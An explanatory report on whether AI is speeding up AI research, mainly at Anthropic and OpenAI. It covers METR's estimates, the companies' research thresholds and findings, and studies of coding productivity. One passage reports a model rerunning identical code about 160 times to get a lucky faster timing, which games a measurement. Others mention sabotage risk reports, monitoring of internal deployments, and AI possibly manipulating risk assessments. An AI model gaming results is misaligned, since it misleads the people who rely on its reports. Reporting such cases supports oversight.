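Ramez Naam, a writer and technology investor, challenged claims of acceleration that September in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* He read the companies' charts as showing that AI had become more capable but was not improving any faster.

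Steady progress is easy to mistake for accelerating progress on a chart of rising scores. If the best model scores 100 points one year, 110 the next and 120 the year after, each model is better than the last, but the pace stays at 10 points a year. If AI had doubled the pace of research, the yearly gain should have grown to 20 points.

Naam's reading would be evidence against an acceleration, but AI could still be making a large contribution, because new improvements may be getting harder to find. If researchers without AI would have gained only 5 points in the latest year, a steady gain of 10 points a year would mean that AI had doubled that year's progress.

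Zvi, who wasn't addressing Naam, says the argument that the rate hasn't changed no longer works once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. He thought someone looking only at released models could reasonably argue that it hadn't changed, apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work with the company's data. It uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many tests, and estimates that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

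Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR says the difference may be because the figures for Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

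METR's results are good evidence that something sped up at Anthropic, but they don't show that Naam misread what was public in September. The Indian Express reports that three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October, so he couldn't have used their scores. METR also studied only Anthropic, so its results don't address his reading of OpenAI's charts.

In its first prospectus, on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in research until after it had happened. Zinner compared the versions and found that, a week later, Anthropic had added that this had already occurred. Benchmark scores arrive only after people have done the research and trained the model, so a straight line on a chart in September is weak evidence about the pace of research that month.

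### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps about 80%, and stresses how uncertain this is. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause.

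Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

In informal Slack polls and interviews, Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. That was double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. It would be accurate to report both that Anthropic's researchers made this estimate in autumn 2026 and that the company's models were improving twice as fast at the time.

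Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded to METR on November 5 in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much." He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace in the coming weeks.

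## What do the formal thresholds require, and what have developers found?

A research threshold needs a definite level so that someone can decide whether a model has crossed it, whereas a company can say that AI is speeding up its research without giving a number. Anthropic sets the level at doubling the pace of AI progress or replacing its whole research staff. OpenAI has two levels. The lower one is for models that help researchers as much as a good engineer would, and the higher one is for full automation of AI research. OpenAI would also treat a fivefold speed-up as a sign that a model had reached the higher level.

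Anthropic declared its threshold met in November 2026, because of models it expected to build.

### Anthropic's two conditions

The research threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons or AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, where it thinks current AI systems are probably strongest and finds their abilities easier to assess. Faster AI progress could also bring on the dangers in the other fields very quickly.

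To meet the automation condition, models must be capable of replacing every one of the company's research scientists and engineers, and doing so must cost no more than five times as much. An AI that could replace nine-tenths of the staff wouldn't meet it, nor would one that could replace everyone at ten times the cost.

The acceleration condition has more parts. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. To count as a doubling, progress has to be twice as fast as both of these:

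- the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI;
- the fastest rate it has actually seen without such help, over at least three generations of models.

Suppose Anthropic would expect a gain of 12 points a year on some index without AI's help, and its best sustained gain was 15 points a year. Progress would then have to reach 30 points a year to meet the threshold.

It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or general productivity gains. And the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

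Doubling the pace of AI progress requires more than doubling a year's gains, because the gains compound. In Anthropic's example of a baseline year, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. A company moving twice as fast would need to make two years of that progress in one, which is an 81-fold increase.

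If computing power still only tripled in that year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three triplings in the time one used to take. On these numbers, AI that doubled the pace of algorithmic progress would speed up AI progress as a whole by only 50%.

### How the test changed

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had no separate threshold for AI research. The company added one in October 2024 for AI systems that could significantly advance AI development. That version also required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Under the current policy, a model counts as having crossed a threshold only if Anthropic concludes that it has, so the burden of proof is now on showing that the model has crossed.

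In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two levels. The lower level, called AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. The higher level was the ability to dramatically accelerate "effective scaling," the combined growth in computing power and efficiency.

In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, relying partly on a survey of its staff. If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. But Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 even though the model hadn't crossed the threshold. This made the threshold finding less important at a time when it was becoming hard to make.

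Two weeks later, on February 24, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. That rewrite and later revisions replaced the two levels with the present threshold. An AI that could do every entry-level researcher's job but no senior researcher's would have crossed AI R&D-4, but it wouldn't meet today's automation condition. Anthropic stopped using the entry-level test while it was finding it hard to say that its models failed the test.

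There is a reasonable case for the change, because the main danger is AI progress that feeds on itself, and replacing junior staff may not be enough to cause it. But the findings before and after the change are answers to different questions. Anthropic's July finding that Opus 5 had not crossed the revised threshold leaves open whether it could do an entry-level researcher's job.

The baseline changed too. The February wording described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year." Instead of specific years, the current wording uses progress before AI began to contribute significantly as the baseline, and Anthropic has to decide when that contribution began.

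In its July revision, Anthropic decided that even a large AI contribution to progress would not meet the threshold if everything else slowed down and the overall pace stayed the same.

Anthropic reasons that the slowdown could keep cancelling out AI's contribution, so progress would stay steady instead of accelerating. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize." The argument works as long as the slowdown lasts. But a company in that position could still depend on AI for much of its progress, and the pace could rise quickly if the slowdown ended.

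### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks self-improvement as one of three dangerous capabilities, along with biological and chemical weapons and hacking. The definitions date from April 2025, and a later edition may word them differently, because the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

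A model reaches High if its effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant," compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. This level measures how much AI helps researchers, not whether it could replace them or how fast AI is progressing. That makes it the closest of the formal thresholds to the productivity claims that companies make in public.

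A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two signs is enough, and one is an AI agent that does a research scientist's job better than any human. OpenAI calls this a leading indicator, since such an agent could exist before anyone sees its effect on the pace of progress.

The lagging indicator requires a full generation of model improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. The company would have to keep up this pace for several months.

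Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, also has levels for machine-learning research in its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework's 2025 editions had one level for accelerating AI development and another for automating the work of a research team.

| Threshold | Replacement of researchers | Pace of progress | Baseline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | All research staff, at up to five times the cost | Twice the baseline, plausibly due in large part to AI | Progress without significant help from AI; no fixed year | Security projects, logging of AI development, public reports; delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead |
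| OpenAI, High | Not tested | Not tested; the level measures help to each researcher | 2024 | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent | Five times the baseline for several months | 2024 | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

METR's central estimate for Anthropic in autumn 2026 was that models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. That is almost the twofold speed-up in Anthropic's acceleration condition but far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. If a regulator treated "crossed the company's research threshold" as meaning the same thing at both companies, it would step in much later at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

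### What a crossing sets off

OpenAI requires stronger security controls for models rated High in biological weapons, hacking or self-improvement. For the first two only, it also lists safeguards against misuse by customers. The difference makes sense because a model that speeds up AI research is dangerous mainly inside the company that uses it. A High or Critical rating in any of the three categories also calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI sees the High level for self-improvement as an early milestone, by which it should have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical.

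The halt at Critical may be shorter than it sounds, because it lasts only "until we have specified safeguards" and OpenAI decides when it has specified them. OpenAI has never publicly tested the rule on self-improvement, but the framework prescribes the same halt for hacking. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the Critical level for hacking and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI then released Astra, and the system card describes it as the most capable model the company has broadly deployed (OpenAI, 2026).

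OpenAI has since added checks that don't depend on any threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI also monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. These checks may matter more for self-improvement than rules about release, because a model can speed up research for months before any customer sees it.

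Anthropic's threshold comes with plans for security, logging and testing, and the company had begun some of this work long before it declared the threshold crossed. By April 2026, it had launched the ambitious security research projects that the policy calls for.

Its recommendations for the whole industry go much further. A developer whose models cross the threshold should be able to argue that even employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. It should also be suspicious of its own evidence, since AI systems might by then be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessment and could manipulate it. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting these recommendations alone.

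The policy also commits Anthropic to delay development in another case, besides when it is clearly ahead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match their level of safety and delay its own work until it does.

These rules are hard to apply to the November declaration, because it wasn't about any existing model. Read literally, the rules require the full external review only after a finding about a particular model, so the declaration doesn't trigger it. But Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is ahead also covers a model that the company "will imminently develop," so an expected model can be enough to trigger that commitment.

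### Measuring the pace of progress

Anthropic uses its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, as METR did, to see whether progress has doubled. A statistical method jointly estimates how hard the benchmarks are and how capable the models are, so Anthropic can compare models that haven't taken all the same tests. It fixes the scale by giving Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, a score of 130.

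It then plots its frontier models' scores against time and draws a straight line through the scores of models that came before Claude Mythos Preview. The slope of this line is the old pace, in points per year. It divides the slope for later models by the old slope, and a ratio of 2 would mean that the pace had doubled.

Anthropic estimates the uncertainty in the scores by recalculating the index 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks. In the July 2026 system card, Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (95% interval 157.3 to 165.4) and Opus 5 scored 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3), which Anthropic rightly treats as a tie.

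These margins are large compared with a few months of progress. Between June 2024 and June 2026, the best score rose from 130 to about 161, or roughly 16 points a year. If the pace then doubled to 32 points a year, models would be 4 points above the old trend after three months, which is about the margin of error for a single model. It would probably take at least half a year, or several new models, to be confident of a doubling.

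The estimated rate of improvement also depends on which models are compared. Anthropic (2026), in the model summaries on its Transparency Hub, gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 169.12, 7 points more than Opus 5 had in July. That is a rate of about 43 points a year, but measured from Mythos 5 in June, the rate is about 27. Neither estimate is sound, because Anthropic recalculates the whole index as it adds models and tests, so scores from different months aren't strictly comparable. The gap between the two rates also shows that two models are too few to estimate a slope.

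Anthropic left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation because it didn't count the model as part of the frontier. Leaving it out probably didn't help Anthropic avoid a high ratio. Opus 5 came out six weeks after Mythos 5 and scored less than a point higher, so including it would probably have lowered the recent slope.

Anthropic accepted that the slope had changed. The card describes a change "already observed for Mythos Preview" and says that Opus 5, which was also above the old trend line, showed no further change. The company called the picture "not conclusive."

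The result also depends on the comparison period. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Zvi. Claude Code came out in February 2025, so AI may already have been speeding up progress in the last eight months of the earlier period. If so, progress without AI would have been slower than METR's baseline, and the speed-up relative to no AI would be greater than 1.9.

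Anthropic's condition covers both why the pace changed and whether it will keep rising, and a slope can't show either. The Indian Express reports that METR "did not see evidence for significant bottlenecks" that would stop further progress. METR also saw signs that AI working entirely on its own would soon play a larger role. This makes the last part of the acceleration condition easier to meet than it would have been a year earlier.

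### Why Anthropic found that Opus 5 had not crossed

The July card covers both conditions. On automation, Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model.

Anthropic used the index and its internal measures to assess acceleration. It judged that AI gave a "meaningful acceleration," and a substantial one on some well-defined tasks. AI helped mostly with carrying out engineering work and less with research judgement. The internal measures didn't jump when staff started using Opus 5. Anthropic would have expected more of its staff to take up the model if it had been a big practical advance on Mythos 5.

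Automated tests used to carry much more weight. Anthropic had a set of research tasks meant to rule out dangerous ability, because a model that failed them almost certainly couldn't speed up research much. Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two. One task is to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic treats a 300-fold speed-up as equal to 40 hours of human effort, and Opus 5 achieved 449-fold. It fell short on writing a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run), passing 81% of the complex tests against a threshold of 90%.

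These tests are narrow tasks with a clear score, so a model can pass them without crossing the research threshold. But Anthropic no longer has a test that its models fail by a wide margin, and it says its finding no longer relies on these tests. That leaves staff experience, the index and the internal measures, most of which Anthropic doesn't publish.

The card also states the acceleration condition more strictly than the policy does. Anthropic writes that it does "not observe a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration." The policy's wording is "observe or expect," so an expected doubling would also count. The policy doesn't require the doubling to have already been sustained, and AI's role in it need only be plausible. Anthropic may have applied the full wording and summarised it loosely, but a company could meet the policy's condition and still truthfully write the sentence in the card.

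METR's verdict on the mid-July models fits this reading. METR calls the research threshold an "early warning threshold" and separates it from whether the models were dangerous. An early warning is supposed to come before the evidence is complete, which is presumably why the policy includes expected doublings and plausible causes.

### The findings so far

| Date (2026) | Subject | Finding | Reason or qualification |
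|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not crossed | Judged against the old entry-level test; Anthropic said this was becoming hard to rule out |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | Not crossed | No sustained doubling due to AI; not close to replacing research staff |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Not crossed | The same two grounds; research ability comparable to that of Mythos 5 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Not crossed | Index score of 169.12 |
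| September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Not crossed | Similar to or less capable than Opus 5.5 |
| October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Not crossed | Much less capable than Opus 5.5 |
| November 9 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not thought to have crossed | Anthropic called the assessment uncertain |
| November 10 | Anthropic as a company | Threshold met | Based on expected models and the overall rate of progress |

Some findings in the table depend on others. Anthropic reached its findings on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 by comparing them with Opus 5.5, and its finding on Opus 5 relied partly on a comparison with Mythos 5. This is a sensible way to save effort on weaker models, but if the judgement on Opus 5.5 was wrong, the findings on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 lose their support.

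Anthropic handles doubt differently for biological weapons than for AI research. It says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model can significantly help people with basic training make known weapons. It "conservatively" treats recent models as if they can, and applies the matching safeguards. Anthropic has also admitted doubt about whether Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.2 crossed the AI research threshold, but it concluded that neither had.

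One reason may be that the safeguards for biological weapons already exist, so assuming the worst requires little extra work. Anthropic says more generally that deciding exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less when the necessary protections are in place. The protections it recommends for automated research are more demanding, and the company doesn't claim to have them all.

New models are released so often that any such table soon goes out of date. In the week Anthropic's shares began trading, Mowshowitz's *AI #195* listed Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Google's Hydrogen and Neon as recent releases.

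### Is OpenAI at its High level?

OpenAI assesses each category separately, so Astra's Critical rating for hacking doesn't determine its rating for AI research. A model can be excellent at breaking into computers without being much help to a researcher designing an experiment.

OpenAI's announcement of a research intern is more relevant. An intern who completes well-defined tasks under direction is less useful than a mid-career engineer, so OpenAI could claim to have the intern but not the engineer without contradicting itself. But the High level depends on a model's effect rather than on how senior its work looks, and several agents that each need some help might together be worth as much as one experienced engineer.

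By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for each day a person worked. If about a third of that time was as useful as a good engineer's, the average researcher had the equivalent of one full-time assistant. The agents' frequent need for help suggests that an hour of their work is less useful than an engineer's, but it doesn't show whether it is less than a third as useful.

The average may also mislead, since the definition refers to every researcher. The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than 11 times as much AI as the median one. Heavy users might have had the equivalent of a whole team while many colleagues had much less than one assistant. These figures make it plausible that OpenAI reached High in 2026, but usage data alone can't establish it. A better test would compare what similar researchers achieve with and without the agents.

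On November 30, OpenAI proposed a different kind of threshold for the industry, a set of shared limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before building anything more powerful. The first limit would depend on whether they could reliably monitor what a model does.

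OpenAI suggests comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and by other tests. A developer can calculate perplexity without asking staff how productive they feel or guessing how fast research would have gone without AI. But it doesn't directly measure research ability. Two models could predict text equally well but differ greatly in how well they run experiments, for instance because one had much more training in using tools.

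## How can AI write most of the code while the research threshold stays uncrossed?

Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 get smaller at each step from code to AI progress. The last is an estimate that AI had less than doubled the pace of that progress, which did not meet the acceleration condition in the company's research threshold.

| What Anthropic reported | Figure | What it concedes |
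|---|---|---|
| AI-written share of merged code, May 2026 | More than 80% | Its system for attributing lines to Claude has gaps |
| Merged lines per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 8x | Almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
| Staff output with AI against without it, March 2026 | 4x (median estimate) | The true figure was probably somewhat lower |
| Effect of AI on the pace of progress, April 2026 | Less than 2x | Depends on an estimate of how far progress responds to staff output |

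The share of code written by AI doesn't show how much work gets done. If Claude wrote 80% of the lines and the total stayed the same, the company would have no more software than before, and its engineers would type less. The eightfold rise in lines shows that Anthropic also produced more code. But AI coding tools produce lines more easily than they do anything else. Deciding what to build and checking that it works take longer, so the number of lines will usually rise more than other measures of output.

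### From lines of code to finished software

The best evidence on how much extra code reaches finished software comes from outside the AI companies. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using records of when each adopted AI tools. They matched every adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because developers who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately.

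The study covers code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. With all three, developers produced:

- 17.3 times as many lines of code;
- 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of related changes);
- 2.5 times as many pull requests;
- 1.3 times as many releases (packaged versions of the software).

They also worked on 1.5 times as many projects. Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still do the later steps, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next step, which is low and means that one can't easily replace the other. In the standard formula, with equal weight on code and human effort, doubling the code would raise a step's output by about 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

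A release counts once whether it adds one feature or twenty, so the 1.3 may understate what developers achieved. But Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps across four app marketplaces, without any rise in total use during the first three months after launch. Their data leave out most software that companies write for themselves, which would include the code Anthropic uses to train models.

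A study of a single company comes closer to Anthropic's situation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software firm whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the firm labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

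Some of that increase came from changes that affected everyone at the firm. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate of the gain due to AI is 1.46x. The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% to 18%, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

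The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Lines changed per developer rose to roughly 2.2 times the earlier level, far below Anthropic's 8x, even though the two companies report similar shares of AI-written code. AI wrote about 29% of American Python functions, and *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that this raised code contributions by only 3.6%. A high share of AI-written code can evidently come with very different increases in output.

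### How much more do staff get done?

The 4x figure comes from a March 2026 poll in which Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI model. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question's wording. It still believes that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

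The wording matters because AI changes which tasks people take on. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would never have had an engineer spend four years on them, so Claude didn't save it four years of work. Respondents may count such tasks even when asked not to.

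METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April to try to separate speed from value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in several ways how much more *valuable* their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so those who did may not be typical. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, which METR tentatively explains by saying that they know how wrong such estimates can be.

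*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a METR trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developers could use AI. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

A re-analysis, *Counting the Bandages* (2026), found that an analyst could summarise the same data as either a 19% slowdown or 24% more hours. With one statistical method, the interval around the 19% just includes zero. The slowdown is therefore less certain than the developers' overestimate of the time they would save, because even that interval is far from the 24% saving they had predicted.

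These results come from early-2025 tools and are a poor guide to later models. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task times by an estimated 18% among developers who had taken part in the first trial and 4% among new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR thinks these figures are probably lower bounds. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore missed much of the work where AI probably helped most. Some developers also had trouble recording their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran.

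Neither trial took place at Anthropic, and its staff had a much better model in March 2026 than anyone in the trials. Their uplift was therefore likely well above 18%, but 4x is probably too high. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a low-confidence guess of 1.55x. This means that staff without AI would have to work 1.55 times as fast at everything they do to be equally productive, which is a demanding definition. The post also predicts that Anthropic employees who have thought about the question in detail would put the figure closer to 1.5x than 4x.

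### Why the whole job speeds up less than the coding

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall effect of speeding up one part of a process:

**S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)**

Here, f is the fraction of the original time spent on the part that is sped up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole job.

If a researcher spends 40 of every 100 hours coding, and coding becomes 10 times faster, those 40 hours shrink to 4. The other 60 hours don't change, so the whole job takes 64 hours and goes 1.56 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the job would go only 1.67 times as fast, so an even better coding model would make very little difference.

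The law also provides a check on the staff's estimate. For the whole job to go four times as fast, AI must speed up at least 75% of it, even if that part then takes no time at all. So if the 4x estimate is right, Claude was already doing much more than coding for the typical researcher, such as running experiments and analysing results. If respondents were mainly thinking of their coding, and coding took 40% of their time, a 4x gain there would make their whole job only 1.43 times as fast.

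Anthropic has found two bottlenecks of this kind. One is human code review, and the other is that staff come up with more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. But f isn't fixed, because a company can hand the slow steps to AI too.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the load on each human reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. This suggests that the company handled the heavier review load without an obvious drop in quality, though reversals only reveal faults that someone noticed and chose to fix that way.

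Anthropic also has an automated code reviewer. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website before the code went live. That is an improvement on human review alone, but not enough to justify ending human review.

Research judgement has been harder to hand over to AI than coding. Anthropic gives an example in its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview. A user asked the model to make some code run faster. After finishing, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to try to get a faster timing by chance. Counting the experiments would overstate how much useful work it did.

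In the first weeks of internal use, staff also claimed that the model had made several major research contributions by itself. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than, or different from, what people first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

### The limit from computing power

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and working faster doesn't give them more of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If experiments already use all the available chips, a researcher who can write code for twice as many experiments has to wait to run the extra ones.

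A toy model shows how much this could matter:

**progress = labour^a × compute^(1−a)**

Labour is the total output of the research staff, including their gains from AI, and compute is the computing power for experiments. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly progress depends on labour. If labour rises fourfold and compute stays fixed, progress rises by a factor of 4^a.

| Exponent a | Progress from 4x labour | Labour needed for 2x progress |
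|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.3x | About 40x |
| 0.3 | 1.5x | About 10x |
| 0.5 | 2x | 4x |
| 0.7 | 2.6x | 2.7x |

The same fourfold gain in labour produces well under a doubling at the top of the table and well over a doubling at the bottom. Nobody has established the value of the exponent. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to estimate how well labour can replace experimental computing power was inconclusive. They found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running models to do research.

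The formula may also be wrong, because it assumes that more labour always helps, however little computing power there is. If labour and computing power had equal weights and were as hard to substitute for each other as code and human effort were in the GitHub study, no amount of extra labour could raise progress by more than 26%.

Anthropic made this kind of conversion in its April card, which put average staff uplift at about 4x. Using its "best estimates" of how progress responds to researchers' output, it concluded that the overall multiplier was below 2x. It added that reaching 2x this way would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or about 40x. The card doesn't give the underlying estimate, but in the toy model, needing 40x to double progress implies an exponent of about 0.19. With that exponent, 4x uplift would speed up progress by only 1.3x.

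Redwood Research finds the 40x figure hard to believe. It uses an exponent of 0.55 and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible. Unlike the toy model, it also attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, and assumes that faster researchers speed up only the algorithmic part. On these assumptions, a true 4x gain in labour would make research 2.15 times as fast and AI progress as a whole about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace of progress would take a labour gain of about 5.3x.

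Across his full range of exponents, a 4x labour uplift speeds up overall progress by 1.3x to 2.1x, so the exponent alone could determine whether Anthropic's progress has doubled. But if his own guess of a 1.55x uplift is right, the overall speed-up is only about 1.2x, and no exponent in the range brings it close to 2x. Anthropic may have overestimated the uplift and underestimated how much progress depends on labour. These errors would partly cancel out, so its April conclusion could be right even if both inputs were wrong.

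Later figures allow a rough comparison. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's staff put their uplift from AI at about 12x. METR estimated that the company's progress had sped up 1.9x and that AI was behind about 80% of the increase, which implies that AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. With an exponent of 0.19, a 12x uplift corresponds to a speed-up of almost exactly 1.6x.

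The match could easily be a coincidence. Staff had weaker models for most of the period METR measured, and estimates like their 12x have been too high before. If their true uplift over the period averaged 3x, for example, the same 1.6x speed-up would imply an exponent of about 0.43. At that exponent, an uplift of about 5x would double progress.

### Could a modest speed-up still compound?

Anthropic argues that AI progress could keep accelerating even if Claude never becomes good at choosing research problems. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If Claude does most of this work and people focus on setting goals, each person can direct far more of it. The better models that result can then do more of the next round.

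One experiment shows what AI agents can achieve by working fast under human direction. Anthropic gave Claude-powered agents an open problem in AI safety: roughly, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Performance had a known floor and ceiling. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the floor and ceiling in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power.

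People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. The result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, but it is still evidence that AI does more for researchers than save them typing.

Claude's judgement may be improving as well. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, gave models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

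The researcher had gone wrong in all of these cases, so the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The improvement over five months is more informative than either percentage.

A model's effect on research also takes time to show up in the pace of progress. Anthropic points out in the April card that the work behind Mythos Preview's high scores was done before staff had the model, so any AI contribution came from its predecessors. It treats this as one reason not to infer that Mythos Preview itself greatly accelerates research. Redwood Research objects that this gets the implication backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research, a stronger one should do so even more. Redwood is right about that inference, but Anthropic had also interviewed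 the people involved and concluded that human researchers had made the main advances without significant help from AI. If so, there was little acceleration from AI to extrapolate from.

Cunningham, who works at METR, and colleagues have tried to work out when the process would sustain itself. They analyze a loop in which more capable models make research more productive, which leads to better algorithms and then to still more capable models. They express the strength of each step as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%, and multiply the elasticities together. If the product is greater than 1, progress keeps accelerating even when the number of researchers and the computing power for training stay fixed.

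They calculate that this would require each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Since coding agents appeared, the increase has been about 9% per point, or 60% of the required amount. In a simplified illustration, one extra point of capability would then lead to 0.6 of a point in the next round and 0.36 in the one after that, with the additional gains shrinking each round and totaling 1.5 points. If each point led to 1.2 more, the gains would grow each round.

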